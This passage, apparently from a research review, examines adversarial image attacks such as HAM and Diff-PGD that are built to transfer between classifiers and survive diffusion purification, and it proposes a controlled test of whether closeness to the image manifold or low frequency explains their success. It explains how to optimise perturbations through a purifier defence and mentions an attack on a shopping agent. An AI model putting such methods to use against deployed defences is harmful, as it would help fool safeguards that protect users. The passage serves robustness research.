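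HAM also enforces its manifold constraint only loosely. At each step, it removes the part of the gradient that points along the noise predicted by the diffusion model, and treats the rest as tangent to the manifold. This excludes only one direction, while a low-dimensional manifold has thousands of perpendicular directions. HAM then takes the sign of the remaining gradient, which can reintroduce a component along the excluded direction. Finally, it matches the mean and variance of each channel of the latent code to those of the clean image, but many unnatural images would also meet this condition.

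The ablation suggests that realism and transfer are separate properties. On its own, replacing the text-based guidance improved the FID from 69.7 to 62.9 but did not improve transfer. Transfer improved when Wang, Wang and colleagues added the gradient projection together with momentum. Momentum also improves transfer in ordinary pixel attacks, so the gain may not come from the projection.

### Surviving because the attack included the purifier

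Diff-PGD takes a more direct route. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, put a diffusion purifier g inside the PGD update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x^t}L\big(f(g(x^t)),\,y\big)\Big).$$

The purifier typically adds the noise from 100 of 1,000 diffusion steps, then removes it in as few as four larger steps to save memory. Xue and colleagues report that the resulting perturbations transfer better than PGD's and are harder to purify. They explain that ordinary attacks are easy to purify because they move images away from the distribution of natural images.

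But this update is essentially an adaptive attack on a purifier. It optimises the perturbation to fool the classifier after purification, so the perturbation should survive well whether or not it lies near the manifold. Testing the geometric explanation would require an attack that stays near the manifold without using the purifier, or a similar one, during optimisation.

Diff-PGD also produces two different images. The first, x, stays within the pixel budget but isn't constrained to look natural. Passing x through the diffusion model gives the second, g(x), which should look natural but may exceed the budget. Researchers testing transfer or purification therefore need to specify which image they use.

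### What would a fair test hold equal?

Perturbation size is difficult to control for because attacks along the manifold generally need larger perturbations. Shamir and colleagues found that attacks kept on their approximate manifold ended significantly further from the original image than attacks kept off it. Such changes can also alter what the picture shows, as when one of their attacks turned a plane into something like a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings. When perturbations are large, researchers should therefore check that people still give the image its original label. Xiao and colleagues found that on-manifold attacks can be effective against a single model, but this doesn't show whether they transfer better than off-manifold attacks of equal size.

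Experiments need to control for frequency separately. Kassis and colleagues defeated diffusion purifiers with a mostly low-frequency attack that used smoothing filters instead of a generative model, though they set no fixed limit on pixel changes and optimised the attack through the purifier. Low frequency alone doesn't guarantee success, since Lin and colleagues found that most of a low-frequency perturbation's energy could remain after purification without misleading the shopping agent.

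A fair experiment would vary closeness to the manifold and frequency independently, with every perturbation at the same l2 length and within the same l-infinity limit. The two explanations then make different predictions about transfer and survival:

| Perturbation | If closeness to the manifold matters | If low frequency matters |
|---|---|---|
| Near the manifold, low-frequency | High | High |
| Near the manifold, high-frequency | High | Low |
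| Off the manifold, low-frequency | Low | High |
| Off the manifold, high-frequency | Low | Low |

If only size matters, all four should give similar results at each length and improve together as the length increases. The letters generated by Stutz and colleagues would be a good place to start because their manifold is known. For photographs, researchers could use the tangent directions of several decoders and check whether the results agree.

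The attacks should also use the same surrogates, random transformations and number of gradient calculations. To keep reconstruction errors out of the comparison, an attack on an autoencoder could add only the adversarial change to the original image:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\mathrm{dec}(z)-\mathrm{dec}(z_0),$$

where z₀ is the unattacked latent code, and then scale that change to the required length. For transfer, the success rate should include only images that the target classifies correctly before the attack. For purification, it should include only those that the whole system usually gets right after purifying the clean image.

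A perturbation near the manifold might fail on the target because it is too short to fool even the surrogate. Researchers could test several lengths and compare how much each one lowers the correct class's score on the surrogate, on the target and after purification. This would distinguish a perturbation that is weak everywhere from one that works on the surrogate but doesn't transfer or survive purification.
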